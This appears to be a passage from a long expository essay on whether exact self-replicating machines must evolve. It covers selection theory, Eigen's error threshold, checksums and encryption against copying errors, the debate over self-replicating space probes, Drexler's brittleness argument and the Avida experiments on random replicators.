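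Suppose a pond holds a million dredgers with scoops coded 010. The code 011 gives a better scoop and 111 a better one still, and copiers flip any given digit once in a million copies. While only one dredger has 011, its offspring will almost never have 111. Once selection has spread 011 through the pond, about one 111 appears each generation. If the copiers never err, selection can still fill the pond with 011, provided someone supplied the first one, but none of those million dredgers can produce a 111.

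Godfrey-Smith accepts that "selection alone cannot produce new things". He mentions the ancient cosmologies of Empedocles and Lucretius, in which many kinds of creature appeared at the beginning of the world and the monsters then died out. Variation arose only once, so selection could not build on its own results. A mixed population of exact copiers would have much the same history.

Some biologists once thought that organisms were limited in this way. Wilhelm Johannsen, a Danish botanist, selected within "pure lines", each descended from a single self-fertilising plant, and found that selection did not change the hereditary type. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype-Phenotype Distinction* describes his view that selection can only sort hereditary types that already exist in a mixed population. Plants turned out to be less limited than he thought. *Standing variation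 and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* reports that all but one of the inbred maize populations studied responded steadily to selection on flowering time, although inbreeding had left little variation to begin with. Part of the response came from this remaining variation and part from new mutations. Identical machines with error-free copying would have neither, so Johannsen's limit would apply to them in full.

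### Yudkowsky's conditions

Yudkowsky based his 2007 reply to Metzger, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, on the Price equation. He argues that how much selection pressure competition produces depends on the covariance between a trait and relative fitness, which can be tiny even where competition is fierce.

Yudkowsky distinguishes covariance from correlation. Two quantities can be closely correlated even if one ranges from 0 to 9 and the other only from 50.0001 to 50.0009, but their covariance will be small. He describes correlation as covariance divided by variance. The divisor is actually the product of the two standard deviations, but this doesn't affect his point. Engineers can therefore weaken selection without making their machines identical, if they keep the differences small enough. If the deep-scooped dredgers had an advantage of one part in 100 million instead of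 one in ten, they would take about 920 million generations to go from 1% of the pond to 99%. Yudkowsky imagines an advantage of this size for a nanomachine with an inherited assembly fault that saves it a single carbon atom.

Corporations are his main example of competitors that hardly evolve. They have limited resources, and they sometimes spin off smaller companies and sometimes fail. But much of a corporation's character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied into a spin-off. If its descendants no longer resemble it after about four generations, the effects of selection fade over the same period. DNA, by contrast, picks up about one error per hundred million bases per generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can therefore spend 768 generations spreading through a population and still be intact when another gene that depends on it arises.

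Bankruptcy weeds out incompetent corporations, but Yudkowsky compares this to selection among stars. Stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be visible in the night sky, but this doesn't make future stars last longer, because stars don't pass on their longevity. He attributes the complex features of corporations mainly to the people who design them and only slightly to bankruptcy. A commenter on the post objected that corporations can copy one another's successful ideas without reproducing. The point is fair, and business practices might evolve this way even if corporations don't, but the practices would also need to stay accurate through many rounds of copying.

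Exact self-replicators have the opposite problem from corporations, since they inherit everything but have nothing new to inherit. Yudkowsky expects advanced nanomachines to copy digital instructions faithfully for thousands of generations, and he endorses a proposal to encrypt the instructions so that any error scrambles them. His full list of conditions comes at the end of the post:

1. The entities replicate.
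2. Their characteristics vary substantially.
3. Their rates of reproduction vary substantially.
4. The characteristics and reproduction stay correlated.
5. Offspring inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations.
6. New individuals frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population.
7. All of this continues through many iterations.

Yudkowsky presents these conditions as together enough for evolution to produce complex adaptations. A change can matter without meeting all of them, as another commenter pointed out, giving the example of a mutation that disables a nanomachine's shut-off. The mixed pond also changes a great deal in its first hundred generations, although its variation doesn't last.

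The list doesn't include new variation as a separate condition, but the LessWrong wiki's summary of the post adds "continuing sources of new variation" to the requirements. Yudkowsky's last condition arguably implies this requirement. By Fisher's theorem, selection among exact copiers uses up the variance in fitness, so the variation in condition 3 can't persist through many iterations unless something renews it.

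### Generations, deaths and resources

Yudkowsky's claim that evolution needs frequent deaths is wrong if he means that no selection can happen without them. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines an individual's fitness over one time step as its births minus its deaths plus one, so an individual that survives without reproducing has a fitness of 1. If none die, individuals with different numbers of births still differ in fitness, and the Price equation still applies.

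Godfrey-Smith illustrates selection in a growing population with the explosion of rabbits in colonial Australia. The fittest rabbits multiplied, but so did many less fit ones. Selection can change the proportions of types while every type is increasing, and it continues to do so as long as the population has room to grow.

Suppose 99 shallow-scooped dredgers and one deep-scooped dredger never die and never stop copying. In each round a shallow-scooped dredger builds one offspring, while a deep-scooped one builds 1.2 on average. Counting the surviving parent, their fitnesses are 2 and 2.2. The ratio is 1.1 again, so the deep-scooped type still needs about 48 rounds to reach half the population. By then there are about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ dredgers. If each weighs ten pounds, they will outweigh the Earth by round 71. In round 70 only 89% of them have deep scoops, so they will run out of material before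 the deep-scooped type has fully replaced the shallow-scooped one.

Smaller machines could double more times before running out of material, but not many more. A hundred doublings turn one machine into about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even single-atom machines would run out after about 266 doublings. If one machine in a population of 100,000 had a 3% advantage, and the population doubled until there was a machine for every atom, the better type would still make up less than 2% of the total. Cumulative adaptation would need many such changes, one after another.

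This is why Yudkowsky doubts that "grey goo", meaning runaway nanomachines that convert everything into copies of themselves, would evolve into anything more interesting. Once it had consumed the Earth, it would have nothing left to build with. Machines made of a material as stable as diamond would need few repairs, apart from reassembling some pieces after an asteroid strike. He estimates that the goo might replace less than one generation of itself before the Sun died.

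The same resources can also support more generations if old machines stop reproducing without dying. A dredger that jams for good after it has reproduced leaves the breeding population without freeing any parts. Suppose a sea contains enough parts for 10²⁰ dredgers. If 1,000 dredgers start copying and the population keeps doubling, the parts run out within 57 generations. If instead each generation consists of 1,000 new dredgers and all the older ones have jammed, the parts last for about 10¹⁷ generations. Evolution over many generations therefore needs turnover among the breeders, whether the old ones die or stop reproducing. Yudkowsky's sixth condition correctly requires births in the breeding population without requiring deaths.

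For exact copiers, the extra generations make almost no difference. If the first thousand dredgers in that sea included both deep and shallow scoops, one type would almost certainly have taken over within a few thousand generations, so every dredger built after that would have the same tape.

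## How close copying can come to being free of error

No physical copier is perfect, so a sea full of dredgers with identical tapes is an idealisation. How closely a real population could approach it depends on how often the copier miscopies a symbol, how long the tape is and how many copies the population makes.

Let *u* be the chance that the copier gets any one symbol wrong, and *L* the number of symbols on the tape. If errors occur independently, the copier gets the first symbol right with probability 1 − *u*, the first two with probability (1 − *u*)², and the whole tape with probability

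(1 − *u*)^*L* ≈ e^(−*uL*)

The approximation is good when *u* is small. The product *uL* is the expected number of errors per copy. For the dredger's twelve digits and a 1% error rate, it is 0.12, which gives a fidelity of about 89%. On the 145,315-cell tape of the first full implementation of von Neumann's design, the same error rate would produce about 1,450 mistakes per copy. To copy that tape with 99% fidelity, a copier could average only one mistake in about 14.5 million cells.

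If a population makes *T* copies of *L* bits each, and each bit has a probability *u* of being copied wrongly, the expected number of altered copies is about *TuL*, as long as *uL* is well below 1. Copying is error-free, in the sense used here, if the expected number of undetected changes over the population's whole history is less than one. A hundred doublings produce about 1.3 × 10³⁰ copies. If each contains 10¹² bits, the copier would have to get fewer than one bit in 10⁴² wrong. No copier is nearly that accurate, so engineers who want error-free copying have to catch the errors after the copier makes them.

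### Error rates in cells and computers

Cells catch errors in stages. The enzyme that copies DNA inserts a wrong base roughly once in 100,000. It cuts out most of its own mistakes as it goes along, and other enzymes repair most of the rest, which brings the final rate down to about one in a billion or lower. In 1991 the geneticist John Drake compared viruses, bacteria and fungi whose DNA differed in length by a factor of several thousand. He found that they all had close to 0.003 mutations per genome in each round of copying. (Yudkowsky's figure of one error per hundred million bases is higher because it covers a whole human generation, with its many cell divisions. It gives each child about 60 new mutations.)

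Hard disk manufacturers typically promise no more than one unreadable sector per 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ bits read. The disk reports these failures, so a computer with a second copy of the data can recover. The errors that could become mutations are wrong bits that the disk returns without warning, and these are much harder to count. Memory chips make errors fairly often. In a 2009 study of Google's servers, Bianca Schroeder and two colleagues found that about 8% of memory modules had at least one correctable error in a year, and about 0.2% had an error that the built-in correction could not fix.

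Suppose a machine's instructions are 10¹² bits long, and its copier gets one bit in 10¹⁵ wrong, which is about how often a good disk fails to read a bit. Then *uL* is 0.001, so one copy in a thousand has an error. Drake's microbes have a mutation in about one copy in 300, and they evolve readily. So digital instructions alone don't make a replicator exact if they are long and nothing checks the copies.

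### The error threshold

Copying can also be too inaccurate for evolution. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that above a certain error rate, called the error threshold, selection can no longer preserve the information in a set of instructions of a given length. In a simple version of his argument, the best type has σ times as many offspring as any other type and is copied with fidelity *Q*.

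1. Let *x* be the best type's share of the population. If every other type has one offspring, the average number of offspring is 1 + (σ − 1)*x*.
2. The best type has σ*x* offspring, but only a fraction *Q* of them are exact copies. The rest join the other types.
3. If errors almost never turn another type back into the best one, its share in the next generation is σ*Qx* / (1 + (σ − 1)*x*).
4. When the best type is rare, its share is multiplied by about σ*Q* each generation. It can persist only if σ*Q* is greater than 1, and its share then settles at (σ*Q* − 1)/(σ − 1).
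5. Since *Q* is about e^(−*uL*), the condition becomes *uL* < ln σ. The longest instructions that selection can preserve therefore have about (ln σ)/*u* symbols.

The table applies this to a twelve-digit tape that gives its machine a 10% advantage. Any error leaves the machine working but removes the advantage.

| Errors per digit | Fidelity | Final share of the best type |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 0 |
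| 0.5% | 94% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 87% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

With the 1% copier, the best type loses more offspring to errors than it gains from its advantage. The dredger would do better with the same copier. Errors in its first nine digits make the offspring sterile, but deep-scooped and shallow-scooped lines lose offspring this way at the same rate, so only errors in the three scoop digits reduce the deep scoop's advantage. While the deep scoop is rare, its share would grow by a factor of 1.1 × 0.99³, or about 1.07, per generation.

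Musso and Feverati (2011), in *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, derive the threshold from Eigen's original equations, which also include death rates. If all types die at the same rate, their result reduces to the condition in step 4. This result holds exactly only in an infinite population. In a finite one, chance eventually eliminates the best type even when the error rate is below the threshold, but this takes several orders of magnitude longer than when it is above. They also simulated populations of 300 Turing machines, which are simple symbol-manipulating programs, for 50,000 generations. The populations evolved towards the threshold, where the machines had about as much active code as selection could maintain.

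The threshold makes the origin of life harder to explain. Without repair enzymes, early replicating molecules could perhaps have maintained sequences of only about a hundred units, too short to encode the enzymes that would have let them grow longer. Engineers can avoid this problem by giving the first machine both long instructions and the means to check them.

Below the threshold, selection can preserve existing adaptations, but cumulative adaptation still requires some copying errors. If a fraction *b* of altered copies are improvements, a population making *T* copies will produce about *TuLb* improvements on average. With *uL* at 0.001 and one improvement per million altered copies, it takes about a billion copies to produce one improvement. A larger population can therefore evolve with a more accurate copier, provided that improvements still appear before the population runs out of time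 or material.

In *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model*, Crosato, Spinney and Morris (2025) found a second threshold, at very high fidelity, in a version of Eigen's model with a finite population. Above it, errors are too rare to keep the population mixed. One type becomes more common by chance, then has more offspring because it is already common, until it makes up nearly the whole population. Later another type replaces it in the same way. In their simulations, 16 types dominated in turn, and the fittest was not reliably the most common. They call this a "fidelity catastrophe", but evolution does not stop. They did not calculate how long each type would last, and allow that a type with a large advantage might dominate for an extremely long time. With no errors at all, these replacements would end, because a type that had died out could never return.

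### Voting and error-correcting codes

One way to catch errors is to store several copies of the instructions and take a majority vote at each position. A dredger with three tapes could do it like this:

1. All three tapes should have the scoop digits 010, but a copying error has changed one of them to 011.
2. Before using the tapes, the dredger compares them position by position. In the last position it reads 0, 0 and 1.
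3. It takes the majority digit, 0, and corrects the tape that differs.

The vote fails only if at least two of the three tapes have an error in the same position. If errors are independent, the chance of this is about 3*u*² per position. With *u* at 10⁻¹⁵ and tapes of 10¹² bits, voting on the whole tape gives wrong instructions about 3 times in 10¹⁸, which would still produce about 4 × 10¹² altered machines in a hundred doublings. With five tapes, at least three must have an error in the same position. The chance of that is about 10*u*³ per position, and the expected number of altered machines falls to about 0.013.

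The dredger has to repeat the vote in every generation. If its descendants copied all five tapes for a hundred generations without comparing them, each tape would collect about a hundred times as many errors as it does in one generation. The first vote after that would leave thousands of machines altered.

Robert Freitas included this kind of redundancy in his 1980 design for a self-replicating interstellar probe. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the central computer has six redundant data caches for the probe's description of itself. The design also has inspection robots called verifiers.

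Storing everything several times takes a lot of space. Error-correcting codes use less, because each check digit protects several digits at once. In a code that Richard Hamming published in 1950, four digits of data go in places 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-digit block. The check digits go in places 1, 2 and 4, with values that make the number of 1s even in each of these groups:

- Check 1 covers places 1, 3, 5 and 7.
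- Check 2 covers places 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers places 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The data 0101 become 0100101. If the sixth digit flips, the block reads 0100111, and checks 2 and 4 fail. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 6, the position of the error, so the machine flips the sixth digit back. The code adds three digits to every four, while triple storage adds eight. But if two digits in a block are wrong, the numbers of the failed checks add up to the position of a third digit, which was correct. The machine flips that digit too, and the resulting block passes every check with three wrong digits. Stronger codes can correct more errors per block, but each can fail in the same way when there are more errors than it can correct.

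### Checksums and a worked case

A checksum detects errors without locating them. It is a short number that a fixed rule calculates from the whole tape.

1. The designers calculate the checksum of the original tape and attach it.
2. A parent copies both the tape and the checksum.
3. A checker calculates the checksum of the new tape and compares it with the attached one.
4. If they differ, the machine destroys the copy and makes another.

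A checksum that just added up the digits would miss a change from 010 to 001. A better rule scrambles the digits so thoroughly that an altered tape has a practically random checksum. If the checksum has *k* bits, the altered tape has one chance in 2^*k* of passing. A cryptographic hash is a long checksum of this kind, often 256 bits, designed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value.

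For an illustration, assume the following:

- The instructions are 10¹² bits long.
- The copier gets one bit in 10¹⁵ wrong, and its errors are independent.
- One machine doubles a hundred times, which takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ copies.
- A working checker examines every copy and destroys every one that fails.
- An altered copy has a random checksum.

None of these numbers comes from a real machine. If *uL* is 0.001, the copier produces about 1.3 × 10²⁷ altered copies. Dividing that number by 2^*k* gives the number that pass the check.

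| Check | Altered copies expected to pass |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 32-bit checksum | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 64-bit checksum | 7 × 10⁷ |
| 128-bit hash | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 256-bit hash | 10⁻⁵⁰ |

The 32-bit figure is somewhat pessimistic because nearly all the altered copies have just one wrong bit, and a common type of 32-bit checksum, the cyclic redundancy check, always catches a single wrong bit. But about 10¹⁴ copies with two or more wrong bits would still go undetected, which is far too many for error-free copying.

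Greater accuracy requires little extra storage or copying. Each extra bit of checksum halves the number of altered copies that pass, so 91 bits are enough to bring that number below one. Even a 256-bit hash adds almost nothing to the length of a 10¹²-bit tape, and the machines have to remake only one copy in a thousand. If the assumptions hold, premise 3 of the argument that every self-replicator must evolve (copies sometimes differ from the original) is almost certainly false for this population.

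### When the check itself fails

The figure of 10⁻⁵⁰ depends on the checker working every time. Suppose it accepts an altered copy through some fault of its own once in 10¹² times. Then about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ altered copies get through, whether the hash has 256 bits or a million. A machine that occasionally skips the check to save time or power has the same problem. More generally, if *f* is the chance that an altered copy escapes a proper check, and *c* is the chance that a copy contains an error the check cannot detect, the expected number of altered copies is about

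*T* × [*uL* × (2^(−*k*) + *f*) + *c*]

A longer hash reduces only the 2^(−*k*) term, so an engineer soon gains more by improving the checker.

Several checkers could help. If three checkers fail independently, each once in 10¹² checks, the expected number of altered copies that pass all three is about 10⁻⁹. But checkers that share a design and a power supply may well fail together. A fault that disabled all three in one copy in 10²⁰ would let through about ten million altered copies. Voting also depends on independent failures, since a jammed writing head could put the same wrong digit on all five tapes.

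Errors can also occur before the machine calculates the checksum. Suppose a cosmic ray flips a digit on a dredger's tape, and the dredger then uses the damaged tape to calculate a new checksum for its offspring. The checksum matches the damaged tape, so later checks will accept faithful copies of the mutation and flag any copy that reverses it. Engineers can prevent this by having machines copy the original checksum and never calculate a new one, but that won't catch a mistake the designers made before they calculated the original.

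A mistake in the original design would be in every machine, so it would not cause selection by itself, but it could stop all of the machines from catching a certain kind of error. For example, if the checker never read the last page of the instructions, errors on that page would go undetected in every generation, and some of them might affect reproduction.

An error that gets past the checker could also lead to many more. The instructions for building the checker are on the tape, so the error might disable it in the offspring. If that offspring could still reproduce, one in a thousand of its copies would contain an uncaught error, and its descendants would mutate at a rate similar to that of Drake's microbes.

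A safeguard may also fail only partly. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, consider a "kill code" that makes a faulty probe shut down, much as a cell with DNA it can't repair may destroy itself. They point out that a mutation could also weaken the code, so that it only raises the faulty probe's death rate. A designer might also set the code to tolerate small changes. In both cases some mutants would survive long enough to reproduce, and selection could favour those with the weakest code.

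### The dispute over space probes

Most of this debate began with self-replicating space probes. According to Freitas and Merkle, Michael Arbib was the first to suggest such probes in the scientific literature, in 1974, and he immediately asked, "What if they start to mutate?" Around 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that extraterrestrial civilisations do not exist, because their self-replicating probes would already have reached us. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a wise civilisation would never build such probes.

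*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) describes their worry as one about mutation. A changed probe might attack the world that built it, or escape the limits on its reproduction and turn all the matter in the galaxy into probes. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) gives the same account. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes it instead as a warning about unconstrained replication. The two dangers need different remedies. A probe with no limit on its reproduction could consume the galaxy while copying itself perfectly, so a checksum would not stop it. Mutation adds a danger only if the original probe has a limit that an error could remove.

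Sagan and Newman's argument gives a civilisation good reason to demand very accurate copying, since a single runaway probe could multiply into a vast number. It doesn't show that the required accuracy is impossible to achieve.

The physicist Gregory Benford wrote that self-replicating machines would mutate as life does because "no template can assure certain fidelity in reproduction". His letter appeared in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of readers' letters that *Physics Today* published in March 1982. He expected cosmic rays to cause changes steadily. In the same set, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued from the second law of thermodynamics that an infallible information system would need infinite energy. They thought the code that stopped probes from cannibalising one another would eventually break down.

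Benford is right that certainty is impossible, but a population doesn't need certainty to go through its whole history without an undetected change. Similarly, even if the Nadjs are right that an error rate of exactly zero would require infinite energy, a rate low enough for error-free copying might require little, since adding a few bits to a checksum makes undetected errors much rarer.

Tipler had already discussed mutation in the paper that Sagan and Newman were answering. As Wiley reports it, Tipler conceded the danger but said that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight, and could build in restrictions so fundamental that any mutated probe would fail from the start. If such a design is possible, it refutes the claim that every self-replicating probe must evolve. It doesn't show that a civilisation would choose the design or build it without a serious fault.

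Wiley adds that "a simple checksum might suffice", but that depends on the number of copies. He estimates that exploring the galaxy would take about 10¹¹ replications, roughly one per star. With the tape and copier from the worked case, about 10⁸ of those copies would be altered, and the expected number that a 32-bit checksum would miss is 0.02. A simple checksum would therefore probably be enough, as long as the checker worked. But Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, cites Sagan and Newman for a scenario in which the probes reach 10⁴⁷ within 150 generations. The expected number of altered copies missed would then be about 2 × 10³⁴ with the same checksum, but only about 10⁻³³ with a 256-bit hash.

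Wiley's estimate of 10¹¹ replications assumes that the probes obey their limits on reproduction. That is reasonable for calculating the chance of a first failure, but the estimate does not show how many copies would follow that failure.

Wiley cites computer memory to show that engineers can achieve such accuracy. Each bit is a small electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to keep restoring it. He says it does so thousands of times a second. The usual rate is about sixteen times a second, but that is still an enormous number of operations across all the world's computers. He calls the worldwide rate of undetected and uncorrected errors negligible, without giving a figure. That claim needs support, given the errors in Google's servers. Memory is reliable partly because many computers add error correction, and a computer without it may not notice a wrong bit. Wiley's example shows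 that active correction can preserve information in a medium that would otherwise lose it within seconds. It doesn't show whether a checker could work unattended for millions of years, as the probes would require.

He also compares a runaway probe to cancer. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, about 100,000 times the number of replications in his galactic mission, and many people never get a malignant tumour. He concludes that even without better engineering, the risk for the whole mission should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. If 40% of people get cancer, the mission's risk is about four in a million.

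This calculation assumes that a probe is as likely to go wrong per replication as a cell is per division, but a probe could be much safer or much less safe. Cancer also usually takes several mutations in one line of cells, so the risk need not be proportional to the number of divisions. A tumour normally dies with its host, while a runaway probe could keep spreading. The comparison is better evidence that layers of detection and repair can work than evidence for any particular level of risk.

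Wiley suspects that the two sides have different machines in mind. Sagan and Newman's fears fit a reckless civilisation that adds self-replication to probes much like ours, while Tipler's confidence fits a far more advanced one with highly intelligent probes. Wiley argues that such a probe should notice when one of its offspring is badly abnormal. This would be a useful extra check, particularly for faults that a checksum misses, but the parent would have the same design as its offspring and might have the same blind spots.

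Ellery sides with Tipler, arguing that several layers of error detection and correction can prevent the mutations that would make probes diverge. He thinks this would also prevent the error catastrophe that Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, expects to destroy any line of probes. But in Kowald's account, errors build up because the probes' components have finite accuracy, which a checksum on the instructions does not measure.

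## Whether a miscopied replicator would still work

An undetected copying error can't spread if the altered machine can't reproduce. In the worked case, about 7 × 10⁷ altered copies passed a 64-bit checksum over a hundred doublings. If only one altered copy in a billion could still replicate, the expected number of working mutants would be 0.07, so most such populations would never have one.

A replicator's evolvability depends on how often its altered offspring can still replicate, and how often they replicate better than their parent. Offspring that replicate no better can matter too, because a later error may produce a descendant that replicates better.

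Only three of the dredger's twelve digits, those for the scoop, can change without making the offspring sterile. A quarter of single errors therefore produce a machine that can pass the error on, which makes the dredger quite evolvable for its size. That fraction might be much smaller for a real machine.

### Drexler's argument

Eric Drexler, an engineer who did much to popularise the idea of molecular machines, argued that a self-replicating machine would not normally be able to evolve. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* reproduces his summary of the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

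1. An evolvable system must regularly tolerate significant structural changes that arrive in small steps, with nothing to coordinate them. Occasionally it must benefit from one.
2. Tolerating a change means that the system still works, and can still compete, after each step.
3. Organisms have to meet this condition, and it affects how they are organised and how they develop.
4. Designed systems don't have to meet it, because a designer can change many parts at once. An intermediate design can be useful as an idea even if it would fail as a machine.

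He concluded, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that building a self-replicating system out of nanomachinery "does not entail building a system capable of evolution". He thought an evolving system would be a separate and difficult goal.

An improvement is much less likely to arise if it needs several changes at once. Suppose a deep scoop also needs a longer arm and a stronger hinge, each of the three features is specified by its own digit, and a dredger with only one or two of the changes jams. With the copier from the worked case, a hundred doublings and no checks, a particular single change would occur about 10¹⁵ times, and a particular pair would occur in the same copy about once. All three would have about one chance in 10¹⁵ of occurring together. If dredgers with one or two of the changes could still reproduce, the changes could accumulate over several generations and the improvement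 would be easy to reach.

Yudkowsky, in comments that Freitas and Merkle quote, explains why organisms should be more likely than machines to still work after a copying error. Evolution reached every living design through small random changes, so another such change is likely to produce a design that works. Human designers jump across large regions of possible designs and use precise patterns that break easily, so a random error in one of their machines is unlikely to produce another workable design, let alone a better one.

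Two readers of the Futurismic article were not convinced. One had deleted random sections of programs and found that much of what remained still ran. The other said people apply a double standard when they call an organism tolerant if it survives and can reproduce, but call a machine broken if it does anything less than its job. This is a good objection, because the relevant test for a self-replicator is whether it can still reproduce. A dredger with a leaky scoop might dredge poorly and still make many copies of itself.

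There is better evidence that engineered things can tolerate random changes. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) tested 22 programs, including 14 production software projects, and found that over 30% of random mutations did not stop a program from passing its tests. The result held for several programming languages and depended little on how thoroughly the tests covered the code. But a program that passes the same tests as before has not improved, and its parts don't have to fit together physically as a machine's do. The study is evidence against the idea that all engineered designs are brittle, but Drexler's conclusion requires only that a replicating machine *can* be brittle, and he seems to be right about that.

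### Neighbours in the space of instructions

A short comment on the website of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, accepts Drexler's contrast between the two kinds of body but points out that evolution acts on the genome. A self-replicator varies through changes to its instructions, so its ability to evolve depends on whether workable designs lie close together in the space of possible instructions.

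The comment gives the example of a machine with quarter-inch pipes. If its instructions list the pipes, fittings, valves and supports separately, changing to half-inch pipes might take ten mutations at once. But the instructions could be so compact that changing one bit alters all the parts together, and the construction process makes them fit. Both sets of instructions would produce equally rigid bodies, but only in the compact set could a single error lead to a working machine with wider pipes.

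This corrects the argument from mechanical parts, though compactness alone isn't enough. Ordinary data compression removes redundancy, and one wrong bit in a compressed file often garbles much of what follows. The example needs instructions in which a single number sets the pipe size and everything else is calculated from it. Engineers often write designs this way to make them easier to revise, so they could make a machine more evolvable without meaning to.

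Biologists make a similar distinction between a blueprint, which describes the finished body, and a recipe, which lists the steps for building it. Freitas and Merkle report that von Neumann favoured a list of steps. Mutations in a recipe can have large or small effects, because a change to an early step can alter the whole body, while a change to a late one may only adjust a detail. The effects of mutations in a blueprint vary less, so a blueprint is safer for a builder who doesn't want the machine to evolve.

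### Encryption that scrambles errors

Encryption can have the opposite effect to the pipe example, moving workable designs further apart without any change to the machine's body. In guidelines from 2000, the Foresight Institute recommended that a replicator carrying its own full description should encrypt it "such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint". This is the proposal that Yudkowsky endorsed. It could work like this:

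1. The builders encrypt the tape and give the constructor the means to decrypt it.
2. The copier, like von Neumann's, reproduces the digits as they stand, without decrypting them.
3. The constructor decrypts the tape before it builds an offspring.
4. If one encrypted digit is wrong, the decrypted text is practically random, and the constructor builds junk or nothing.

The guideline works only if the cipher makes every decrypted digit depend on every encrypted digit. Some simple ciphers instead combine each digit of the message with one digit of a secret key, so an error in one encrypted digit changes only the same digit of the decrypted text. Many others encrypt the text in short blocks, often of 128 bits, and an error may scramble little more than one block.

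The dredger's tape has twelve binary digits, so 4,096 tapes are possible, and eight of them give a working machine. Without encryption, 25% of errors leave the dredger fertile. With encryption, an error replaces the original text with one of the other 4,095, more or less at random, and only seven of those work, so the share falls to about 0.17%.

A longer tape gives far more protection. If a machine works only when 1,000 particular bits are right, a scrambled tape has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of having them all right. In this respect the encryption is equivalent to a 1,000-bit checksum. It also needs no separate checker that might fail, because the constructor must decrypt the tape before it can build anything from it.

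Scrambling doesn't prevent errors, and the guidelines include a separate rule that replicated information should be error free. The copier still miscopies one tape in a thousand, but the mutants are sterile, so no later generation inherits the difference. Some parts and energy are wasted, and a machine with only a scrambled tape can't identify which digit was wrong. To recover such copies, builders also need voting or an error-correcting code, which the machine would apply to the encrypted digits before decrypting them.

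Decryption also takes time and energy, so an unencrypted rival might reproduce faster. But a copying error is extremely unlikely to turn an encrypted machine into an unencrypted one that works, so someone would have to build the rival. A more serious problem is that encryption protects only what is on the tape, and some defects in a machine's body might pass to its offspring by another route.

### Random replicators in Avida

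Drexler's argument is about machines that nobody has built, but researchers can test the evolvability of self-copying programs. Avida is a virtual world in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Experiments there usually start with a program that one of Avida's designers wrote. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) asked in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* whether Avida's programs evolve because of that designed ancestor or whether any replicator there would evolve. To find out, they searched for replicators that nobody had designed.

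They generated 3 billion random programs from Avida's 26 instructions, a billion each at lengths of 8, 15 and 30. To count as a replicator, a program had to divide before it had executed 20 times as many instructions as it contained, and its offspring had to be able to replicate too. Many programs failed the second requirement because they divided once into two programs that could not reproduce. They found 170 replicators, about one in 18 million programs. Six were of length 8, 58 of length 15 and 106 of length 30.

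The team then switched off Avida's random mutations to see how well each program copied itself. The six shortest replicators all made exact copies, but the other 164 had code that caused errors. Each miscopied itself in the same way every time, and most produced shorter offspring. This seems to support the view that replicators vary by nature.

Part of the result may have come from a setting in Avida. In a follow-up, *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015) explain that Avida had given offspring more memory than they needed, which could interfere with exact copying. When they fixed the length at 15 and rechecked the same billion programs, they found 75 replicators, of which 22 copied themselves exactly and 53 did not. Miscopying seems to be common among replicators that arise at random, but an engineer can choose one of the exact copiers.

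To test evolvability, LaBar and colleagues used each of the 170 replicators to start ten populations of 3,600 programs, which evolved for 1,000 generations. On average, an instruction changed in one of every ten divisions, and insertions and deletions each occurred once in 200 divisions. Programs could increase their fitness only by copying themselves faster. Most lines more than doubled their fitness, but about 3% of the replicators did not, and the team called these evolutionarily sterile.

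"Sterile" is a strong word for lines that failed to double their fitness, since it would include one whose fitness rose by 90%. A replicator that was already fast might have little room to improve. But these populations had plenty of errors. A program of 15 instructions has only 375 possible single-instruction changes (15 places with 25 alternatives each), and each population went through roughly 360,000 changed instructions. These lines probably had few good designs within reach.

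A second experiment tested whether replicators could evolve new abilities. Programs now reproduced faster if they performed any of nine logical operations on numbers from their environment. The team started ten populations of 10,000 programs from each of the 58 replicators of length 15, and ten from the hand-written ancestor of the same length, and ran them all for 10,000 generations. All 58 replicators evolved at least one new ability in at least one population. The hand-written ancestor did worst, with only one of its ten populations evolving anything new, though that one evolved two abilities.

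LaBar and colleagues conclude that random replicators are better at evolving complex functions than designed ones. A single hand-written program is limited evidence for such a general claim, especially since it was written for evolution experiments and not to resist evolution. The result still shows that a designer can unintentionally make a replicator less evolvable.

The follow-up suggests a reason. Of its 75 replicators, 62 used one method of copying, 12 used another and one combined the two. The 62 included the lines that became the fastest copiers, but 36 of them never evolved a new ability in any of their ten populations, compared with only two of the 12. LaBar and colleagues then took the fittest descendants from populations that had evolved for speed and let them evolve again, this time rewarding the new abilities. Among the 62, the number that could evolve any new ability fell from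 26 to 7. Mutations that sped up copying had filled places in the 15-instruction program that a new ability would have needed. The hand-written ancestor may have had a similar problem, because it was initially more than twice as fast as most of the random replicators.

### From Avida to engineered machines

In Avida, a replicator can copy itself without being able to evolve well, even though that world was built for evolution. We can't infer from this how often the same would be true of machines.

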